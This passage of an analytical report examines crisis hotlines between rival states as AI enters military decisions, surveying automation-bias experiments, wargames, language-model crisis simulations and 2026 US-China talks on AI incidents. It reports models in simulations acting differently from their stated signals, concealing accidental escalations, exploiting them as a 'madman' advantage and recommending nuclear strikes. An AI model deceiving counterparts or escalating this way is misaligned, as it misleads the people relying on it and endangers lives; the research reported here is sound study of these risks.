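In a hypothetical example, B has lost its radar data, and its leader initially sees a 10% chance that A attacked and a 90% chance of an accident. B's software would flag 90% of real attacks. A leader who trusts the software thinks it would also flag 5% of accidents as attacks, while a leader who doubts it thinks it would flag 30%. The software now flags an attack, and A then sends the message "accident". As in the earlier example, an honest state sends this message 90% of the time and an attacker sends it 50% of the time. Only 10% of attackers would add a visible stand-down.

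| What B's leader has seen | Belief in an attack if he trusts the software | Belief in an attack if he doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | 67% | 25% |
| The warning and A's message | 53% | 16% |
| The warning and A's message, with a stand-down | 18% | 4% |

Both leaders received the same warning and the same authentic message, but the one who trusts his software still thinks an attack is more likely than not.

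A can't tell which kind of leader it is writing to. If A wrongly assumes that B doubts its own software, it will expect words alone to lower B's belief in an attack to 16%, when the actual figure will be 53%, and may decide that a stand-down isn't worth the risk. The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because if A assumes that B's leader will do whatever the screen suggests, A may prepare for retaliation that B isn't planning, and B will see those preparations.

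B can also misjudge how far A relies on machines. If A has often said that its officers approve every strike, B's leader may find it hard to believe that a program acted alone, and might start out thinking an attack and an accident equally likely. He would then still put the chance of an attack at 63% after A's plain message, even if he doubts his own software. General assurances of human control can therefore make a later malfunction report less believable. A would do better to say in advance which of its systems can act without an officer.

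### Aircraft on a screen

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people use a machine's advice in a simple military task. The study recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had finished testing and training or was still undergoing them.

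People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after advice from the program. Their estimated rate peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The 16% estimate may be based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

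Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after advice from AI, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. This is worrying because a leader who has never had to read a missile warning has little reason to trust his own reading of it.

Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since advice is partly meant to correct people who are wrong. The curve shows how much people relied on the program, which is only part of automation bias. The analysis also adjusts for differences between countries instead of comparing the countries, so it doesn't show whether Chinese participants relied on AI more than Americans did.

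In a later experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In easier rounds where AI advice contradicted a participant's first answer and the participant could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

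The cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the source. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the source had been extensively tested, whereas this made almost no difference to the public's answers.

Military training is one possible explanation. But the cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and had more experience with AI. They had also volunteered in return for a little course credit. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered, or whether a general with 30 years of service and no AI training would do as well.

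Training didn't seem to reduce the opposite error, rejecting correct AI advice. Cadets did so in 44.4% of cases and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues note that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. Still, rejecting a machine's advice can be as harmful as following it. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

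The experiment couldn't test what happens when a machine gives no warning and people miss a threat, and it didn't test trust that builds up over years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. That could be a problem for missile warning. NORAD's officers held thousands of conferences about doubtful sensor readings in 1979 and 1980, which gave them practice in doubting what their screens showed. A system with far fewer false alarms would give their successors less of this practice.

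Participants in both experiments knew whether their advice came from a machine, but a commander reading a finished intelligence report may not. The false report on the Chinese cargo ship circulated across the US military, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Biddle stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) that a person was directly supervising the language model. Training officers to question AI will do little for those who don't know they are reading AI output.

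### What the American and Chinese militaries seem to think of AI

The West Point cadets liked AI more than the public did but had less faith in its accuracy. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

Senior American officers already use AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, a targeting system called Maven helped commanders in the war against Iran get information within minutes that would previously have taken hours or days. Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) reports that the top American general in South Korea has said he regularly consults ChatGPT about command decisions. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, one speaker argued that AI is appropriate across nearly all of nuclear command, except for authorising a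 launch without human supervision. This suggests that the United States could come to rely on AI widely in preparing a decision but hardly at all in the final step.

None of these studies surveyed Chinese officers. The Chinese participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment were ordinary city dwellers. A government's endorsement of human control is weak evidence of how much its officers trust a warning.

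*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives one reason why states might rely on AI to different degrees. A state that fears losing its forces in a first strike may be more willing to automate its response to save time, while one that is sure it could retaliate has less need to take risks with AI. By this argument, the United States should judge China's likely reliance on machines partly by how safe China thinks its missiles are. China's preference for secrecy makes that hard to judge, and a hotline wouldn't remove its reasons for secrecy.

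### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might also advertise its reliance on machines to frighten a rival. A leader who threatens nuclear war may seem to be bluffing, since carrying out the threat could destroy his own country. Fear of that outcome would not stop a computer. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether relying on machines makes a nuclear threat more believable.

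The Soviet Union built something close to such a system, called Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once activated, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it couldn't, it gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. A person still made the last decision, but cutting the leadership's communications could have helped bring about that decision. Some form of the system may still be active.

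In the experiments, British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps control of the decision. In the other he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on. The table gives the effect of the automated threat compared with the ordinary one.

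| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for crossing Putin's redline | Belief that Russia might launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed it, up from 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No difference, at about 39% | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

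In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz explicitly told participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the other two studies, which may be why the effect on support for crossing the redline was weaker in the second.

The politicians' answers are harder to explain, because they were less willing to cross the redline even though they didn't think a nuclear launch was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less certain of their estimates, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer as they could with a person. Another possibility is that backing down from a machine is easier to justify to voters. Each politician read both versions, which makes a small sample more useful but may have encouraged some to answer the two differently.

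If the politicians did worry that they couldn't bargain with a computer, automated threats pose a problem for crisis lines. Suppose NATO aircraft take off on a training flight and Russia's automated system mistakes the flight for an attack. A call to Putin would help only if he could still switch the system off. But if NATO knows he can, it may expect him to do so before the system fires, and the threat will lose some of its force. A government that wants such a threat to work therefore has a reason to say calling is pointless, whether or not this is true.

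Participants in the experiments also know that the system is on because their own intelligence agencies have confirmed it, whereas a real government would have doubts. A message on a crisis line could prove that Putin had said the system was on, but NATO would still have to find out whether it existed.

Neither the aircraft experiments nor the nuclear ones tested how people assign blame after an autonomous system has caused an incident. The British public expected more accidents from an automated system. If B's leader thought the same way, he might more readily believe A's message that a program had acted alone, but he might also be angrier with A for having switched it on. An experiment would have to measure separately whether people believe that nobody ordered an attack and whether they forgive the government responsible.

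### Games about a rival's algorithms

Wargames let participants respond to a crisis as it develops. RAND, an American research organisation, published an early one on this subject in 2020, in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players signalled resolve by changing how much independence they gave their autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The game predates today's language models, and its main findings don't concern crisis lines.

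In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran two games as an experiment, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, who all had at least ten years of national security experience, advised Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other learned that those capabilities were unknown. The crisis was otherwise the same for both groups.

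In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, which ranged from quiet diplomacy to military pressure. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level of response ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Players who didn't know chose more responses in the middle of the scale, partly to see how Purple would react. The average level of pressure was about the same in both groups.

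A clearer difference appeared in the third round, after Purple had attacked Green's satellites, radars and airfields with conventional weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes that might leave room to de-escalate. Players who did not chose heavier but still non-nuclear strikes, and argued that these would keep the war from growing. CSIS concludes that intelligence gaps about a rival's algorithms could make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

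This is the best evidence here that uncertainty about a rival's machines can change what people do, but it is weak. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups, and only this one was statistically significant. If the intelligence estimate had no effect, six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would have a 26% chance of producing at least one. Players also talked to others in their group before choosing, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers.

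The players were experienced officials, and both groups wanted direct contact with Purple. Those who knew about its AI hoped that clear messages through diplomats would prevent Purple's warning software from misreading their surveillance flights. The other group wanted even more diplomacy, so that each side could learn how the other used AI. But CSIS had scripted Purple to escalate whatever the players did. Players could choose diplomacy, but they couldn't change Purple's moves through live conversation. The games therefore didn't test whether talking would have helped.

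Some players thought Purple's software would be slow to predict war because wars are rare in its training data, but that depends on how Purple set it up. A government that is very afraid of missing an attack might set its software to flag weak evidence, much as Schelling's worried states accepted more false alarms. Green would need to know about that choice as well as the data.

### A machine that fires in the Taiwan Strait

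In autumn 2025, the Hoover Institution at Stanford University ran a game in which an AI system worsened a crisis over Taiwan. Keating, who describes the game in his article, took part with a group of American congressional staffers and China specialists. They played senior Chinese military leaders advising Xi Jinping.

A Chinese naval commander asked to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region and fire at threats. The hub was untested in combat and had reached 95% accuracy in trials. If this meant one wrong judgement in 20, and the errors were independent, the hub would have a 36% chance of getting 20 judgements in a row right. Keating's group allowed the hub to operate but required a person to give the final order to fire.

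A few days later, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed several Americans. The United States began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the players' intelligence suggested that Washington was about to announce a formal alliance.

According to Keating, every group kept a human in charge of firing, however dangerous the crisis became. The West Point cadets were similarly cautious. But the players were Americans imagining how Chinese leaders would think, so their choices are poor evidence about the Chinese military. The malfunction and the American reaction were scripted, so we can't infer from the game how likely either would be.

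It does show how hard the first message would be to write. The Chinese leaders would have to tell Washington that a system had fired by itself, even though they had ordered that no system should. An American president who believed that order had been in force might conclude that an officer had approved the shot. Beijing could offer evidence, such as the hub's logs and proof that it had switched the hub off, but if the incident had killed people, the president would be under pressure to respond before anyone had examined the logs.

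Keating doesn't say whether his group could contact the American side, or describe any attempt to do so. The game therefore tested how people use a dangerous machine before an accident, and it offers little evidence on whether a crisis line could limit the damage afterwards.

### Nobody in these studies varied the line

None of these experiments and games compared people who had a crisis line with people who didn't, or an authentic message with one that might be forged.

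One reason may be the number of games and players required. Suppose half of all games without a line ended in war, and a line reduced this to 30%. Researchers would need about 90 games with a line and 90 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large an effect at the usual significance level. They would need more games to test a line that a forger might control. Each game would also need live players on both sides, since a scripted rival can't be reassured.

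A survey experiment would be much cheaper. Researchers could show people a machine's warning, ask how likely an attack is, and then show them a denial from the rival. They could vary how reliable the machine is, whether the denial is authentic, and whether it comes with a visible stand-down. This would produce measured versions of the hypothetical figures for B's leader, although people answering at home would not be under pressure from generals waiting for a decision.

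## Simulated crises in which language models play the leaders

Few experienced officials have time to play all the games that a proper test of a crisis line would need. Language models can play hundreds of games in hours, and in several recent studies they have led fictional nuclear powers through a crisis. None of these studies varied the line either, but they are still relevant. Some officers already consult chatbots about their decisions, so a model could soon draft A's message to B, or advise B's leader on whether to believe it. The games also record each player's statements, actions and private written reasoning, a combination that historians seldom have for real leaders.

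### A signal and an action on every turn

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had five models act for invented nations. All five escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected what the models did.

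In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set up longer contests between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The two rival states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, so one had better technology and more nuclear weapons while the other had a larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

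On every turn, each model assessed its rival and forecast the rival's next move. It then chose a signal, the move it said it would make, and an action, the move it actually made. It picked both from a list of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the options' descriptions.

Two rules strongly affect the results. First, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Second, the players moved simultaneously, and each saw the other's signal only on the next turn, along with the action it had accompanied. A signal could therefore build or damage a reputation, but it couldn't stop a move the rival was about to make.

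Payne also added accidents. Once a player chose any nuclear option, even a hint that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would make the action one to three steps more severe. Only the player whose action had changed learned that the change was an accident.

### How often the players did what they said

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

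| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it threatened an all-out strike | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it launched an all-out strike | 0% | 14%, all by accident | 7% |

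The match rates are less precise than they look. All the diplomatic and conventional options score between 3 and 100, so a player could announce a formal protest (3 points), send troops across the border (50 points) and still be counted as matching its signal. Most of the nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so almost any difference there counts as a mismatch. This may partly explain why Claude matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels but went further than announced in 70% of its mid-level actions. Some gaps were too large to be explained this way. In one game, Claude signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened its rival's cities.

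Accidents also distort the record. In another game, GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes and chose the same action, but an accident turned it into an all-out attack. In describing how the model exploited its reputation for restraint, Payne lists this turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000. By a rough count from the table, players went well beyond their signals about 105 times. If the figures treat every accident this way, the 46 accidents could make up as much as two-fifths of those cases.

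### Accidents that nobody explained

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The affected model was told what had happened and prompted to consider telling its rival, but Payne reports that no model disclosed that an escalation had been unintended. Some looked for an advantage in the accidents. After one of its own, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had a "'madman' window", because the rival might now expect it to escalate unpredictably.

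The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. After Claude had one, GPT-5.2 described its opponent as showing "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

The game's design encouraged that reading. Each player saw a list of its rival's recent signals and actions, with a warning beside any action that went far beyond the signal. The worst nuclear cases stayed in a separate "betrayal memory", where they could influence a player for ten turns or more. An accident would apparently have appeared on the same lists, with nothing to distinguish it from a lie.

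A player also had little to gain by explaining an accident. If A has an accident on turn 5, it can explain on turn 6 at the earliest. B reads the explanation on turn 7, after it has already chosen its response, and has no way to check the claim. A's message also came too late in the minute-by-minute version of Jiang's scenario. In two games, the accident itself caused an all-out nuclear war and ended the game before the player could explain, as a critic points out in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

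The rules gave the models little reason to explain accidents, and none did, so the games can't show whether a rival would have believed an explanation. But if accidents caused as many as two-fifths of the large jumps, a sensible rival should have taken such an explanation seriously.

### Escalation without concessions

The most widely reported result was that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use and 76% involved threats of an all-out strike. Payne's 95% figure counts any game with an action that scored 450 or more. Two of the options above that score are threats, so the share of games in which a nuclear weapon went off may be a little lower. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and accidents caused it in the other two.

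The LessWrong critic objects that accidents could only make an action more severe. Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more frequent than it was, since actions at or above the tactical level made up at most 11% of any model's choices.

In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving something up. Some of these concessions were very small, such as a symbolic gesture of restraint or a reduction in patrols. Another was to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire. Models under pressure sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened in 6.9% of choices.

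Threats seldom worked. Models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival chose a milder action on the next turn in 27% of cases. The rate was lower after a tactical nuclear strike, and Payne gives two figures for it, 14% and 18%.

Being believed didn't always help, either. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually kept its promises of restraint. Its rivals learned to trust those promises, pushed harder because they expected no strong response, and won all four of their games against it. When two copies of Claude played each other, both had high credibility, yet they still reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. A believable reassurance can calm a rival that is afraid, but a rival that wants territory can exploit it, and players won these games by taking territory.

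GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with a deadline. It won six of its eight deadline games and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all of them, compared with 17% of the games without one. Payne thinks that its training, in which people rate a model's answers, gave it a strong preference for restraint that no longer held when defeat was close and final. But the deadline scenarios also had more alarming instructions. In one, both players read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and another included the statement that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

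### Off-ramps, until one side had to win

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected similar results but didn't get them. The two analysts, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list.

In the first version, the two states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways to de-escalate, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

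League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so chance could account for some of the difference. They also can't tell whether the free choice of moves or the free choice of goals kept the first two versions calm. But the third version is a useful warning for anyone who writes a model's instructions, because an official might think "resolve this on our terms" was an ordinary request to an adviser.

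Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, doubt that crisis games between language models can tell us much about war between people. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement. Human players bring their careers, private doubts and tolerance for risk to the game, and researchers can ask them afterwards why they acted as they did. A game between language models instead produces data about the models. Panda and Reddie would rather use the models to write scenarios, help human players think through an adversary's responses, and sort the notes afterwards.

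This is a strong objection to using the games to predict what Washington or Beijing would do. It matters less if the games are used to predict how a model would respond when someone in either capital asks it for advice. League and Dawson give this reply, and they expect people and AI systems to make future decisions together.

### A benchmark with single questions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 short scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The models included GPT-5.2, several Chinese models, and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne tested. Each model answered every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

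Models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers on escalation, and to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises partly because the first figure is a rate per answer and the second is a rate per game. An average game in his study had about 16 turns, or about 31 choices. If each choice had carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of the games would have included nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rewards and history that build up over a long game, whereas a model in the benchmark answered once and gained nothing by being forceful.

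The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, compared with 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference between countries may be reasonable, because nuclear states have different policies.

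The benchmark left out some of the options that matter most for a crisis line, such as sending a private signal or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all topics, they mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, for example proposing diplomacy backed by pressure.

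### The model, its training text or the rules

The rules seem to best explain why escalation was so common in Payne's games. A player gained ground by being more forceful than its rival and would usually have lost ground by conceding, so a model trying to win had little reason to choose any of the eight conciliatory options. League and Dawson's results fit this explanation, since their players became dangerous only when one of them had to win.

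Different models behaved very differently under the same rules. In one of Payne's scenarios, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond hints of nuclear use, while Claude and Gemini went as far as threatening an all-out strike within 16 turns. The models in the benchmark also answered identical questions differently. The rules can't explain these differences, so something in each model's design or training must.

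Panda and Reddie emphasize the training text. Writers on nuclear strategy, including Schelling, have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their more doubtful private discussions seldom enter a model's training data.

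Two findings support the idea that training text affects models' decisions. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. A model in a nuclear crisis might likewise be repeating the Cold War. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state that was about to defeat a defenceless opponent anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs, although the instructions never did. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may be responsible, but can't inspect the training data. Five of the nine models recommended a strike in most runs whatever the language, so training text can't be the whole explanation.

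On this evidence, the rules account for much of the general level of escalation, and the models account for the differences between players. The influence of the text is plausible but hard to isolate. To make progress cheaply, League and Dawson propose running one fixed version of one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying only the goals and the way players choose their moves.

The same method could test a crisis line. Payne has published his code, so researchers could change it to deliver each signal before the rival acts, let a player attach evidence to a report of an accident, and stop rewarding the more forceful side. They could also have a forger send messages over the line in some of the games. The results would apply only to the models that played, but they would show which experiments are worth repeating with people.

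### Models that write, translate or assess messages

Suppose A's officials ask a model to draft the message about the relay. The models in Payne's games left out the main point of such a message, which is that nobody ordered the action. A drafting model instructed to protect A's position might also omit this or word it vaguely. An official can catch the problem by checking the draft for a clear statement that nobody ordered the action. Having the model only fill in the blanks in a prepared text would be safer still.

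Translation errors are harder for the sender to catch. The receiving side translates messages on the Washington-Moscow link, so A would never see how B's software had translated its messages. The nearest evidence comes from civil emergencies. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, found that a translation can look adequate and still distort how urgent a message is. When people and models rated the urgency of the same scenarios in many languages, the people were consistent, but a model's rating of a single scenario could range from "not urgent" to "critical" depending on the language. The study mostly tested small models that anyone can download, and many of the languages have little written material online. The best current models would probably do much better in Russian or Chinese, though a small error in tone could matter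 more between two frightened governments than in a flood warning.

Even a perfect translation might change the advice. Touchent gave Claude an English prompt and told it to reason in English or in Japanese. Claude recommended a strike in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English had raised the rate from 40% to 93%. Touchent didn't test Russian or Chinese. B's staff could reduce these risks by having a person translate the message separately and by giving the original text to anyone who uses the model's version.

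Assessment is probably the most dangerous of these uses, because a leader can't easily check a judgement about a rival's intentions. In Payne's games, the models attributed accidents to the rival's character. The benchmark also showed that answers can change between runs, so a leader who asks only once won't learn that another run might have given the opposite answer. B's staff should ask many times and report how the answers were divided. Even if the runs agreed, the answer could be wrong. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

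The names of the countries may affect the assessment too. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which destroying an enemy missile battery would save 1,000 of a state's own civilians and kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The evidence is one blog post with a few dozen runs, but B's staff could easily check for the same problem by swapping the names and asking again.

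A sender could also tailor its messages to a model that assesses them. League and Dawson note that a state could predict a rival's decisions better if it knew which models the rival used. A could also test hundreds of drafts on B's model until it found one that the model rated as sincere. An honest A might do this to avoid a misunderstanding, and a deceptive A would do it to mislead B, so B would learn less from the model's rating even if the message was authenticated.

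Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame that relies on language models should inform crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument for its safety that others can audit. The same standard seems reasonable for a model that handles messages on a crisis line. A developer could show fairly directly that a model fills in a prepared text correctly, but it would be much harder to show that it can recognise an honest explanation, because there are few real cases to test it on.

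Any such safety case would also go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI GPT-6.2 by November 2026, so the models in Payne's games and in the benchmark are no longer the companies' best. The newer models may be calmer or more aggressive, and we can't tell which from either study. A government that wanted to use one would have to test the exact version, with the instructions and documents it would have in a crisis, and retest it after every update.

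## What governments have agreed on AI incidents and crisis communication

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Leaders of the two countries had never before taken a common position on AI and nuclear weapons. Six months earlier, an American arms control official had publicly invited China and Russia to match a promise on human control that the United States, Britain and France had already made. China's affirmation in Lima partly matched that promise.

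The Lima sentence isn't a treaty, and neither government can check whether the other follows it. But governments usually negotiate the wording before publishing such a text, so it is good evidence of what they will accept in public. When two governments publish different versions of the same agreement, the differences may show what they failed to settle.

This sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would not have stopped State A's program from disabling B's relay or B's software from reporting an attack. It also gave neither side a way to report a mistake. Biden's officials had discussed AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, but the two governments did not hold a second round of talks before he left office.

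### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Military contact began to recover before the AI talks did. In December 2025, Alvaro Smith of the U.S. Department of War met a Chinese major general in Washington and said the United States supported a wider range of contacts between the two militaries, according to the department's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*. Days before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese analysts expected the two leaders to discuss communication channels on military AI risks.

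At that summit, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would help Washington learn about China's progress in AI and its vulnerabilities. That prospect may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to send officials who say little.

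The White House's account of the May summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), adopts a Chinese phrase that the two countries may understand differently, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". American nuclear specialists normally use "strategic stability" for a balance in which neither side is tempted to strike first. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, Beijing uses its phrase for the whole relationship, including politics and trade. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

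The White House also announced that both leaders wanted to denuclearise North Korea, but Chinese statements did not confirm this. One government's report of a shared commitment is therefore weak evidence that the other has accepted it.

Trade officials took the next step. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported AI talks during US-China economic consultations. Lonergan writes that when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, the Americans proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency".

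After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version is almost the same, except that it uses the term "SI", short for super intelligence, and gives the date of the next exchange as "by" November.

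SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use it. But Beijing used "AI" throughout its own list. The difference could matter to a duty officer, because A's defensive program might be a simple set of if/then rules that nobody would call super intelligence and some engineers wouldn't call AI.

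Neither version of the channel mentions national security, although the American proposal did. The omission could widen the channel to cover civilian accidents, or it could mean the two governments hadn't agreed to include military ones.

Beijing announced, in a separate paragraph below its eight results, that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact seemed meant to make stability more durable, ABC News reported. The American list could help Trump show what the visit had achieved, but officials below him still had to write the procedures.

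### November's meetings

Officials from the American and Chinese militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy head of a bureau in the Chinese military's international office, led the Chinese side. They discussed ways to communicate quickly and effectively, according to Newsroom America. Officials at this level can compare procedures and draft a text, but they would need their superiors' approval to change who may answer a call.

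Ten days later, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson said the meeting had covered how to carry out the presidents' agreements and avoid miscalculation (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). Neither government's account of the meeting mentions the memorandum.

Negotiators were apparently still working on the memorandum. Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, a Russian news item from 15 November, relays a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks. The two sides were trying to reach agreement before their leaders met again in Shenzhen. The report is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources, but it suggests that delays in agreeing on rules can come from Washington, even though China has a record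 of leaving calls on existing lines unanswered.

The two militaries also held their annual talks on safety at sea and in the air from 18 to 20 November. According to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), officers in Shanghai reviewed how both sides had followed their existing rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and discussed topics for 2027. These rules don't depend on the new memorandum. They would help if A's and B's warships met in disputed water, but they wouldn't help anyone find out what a program had done on a computer network.

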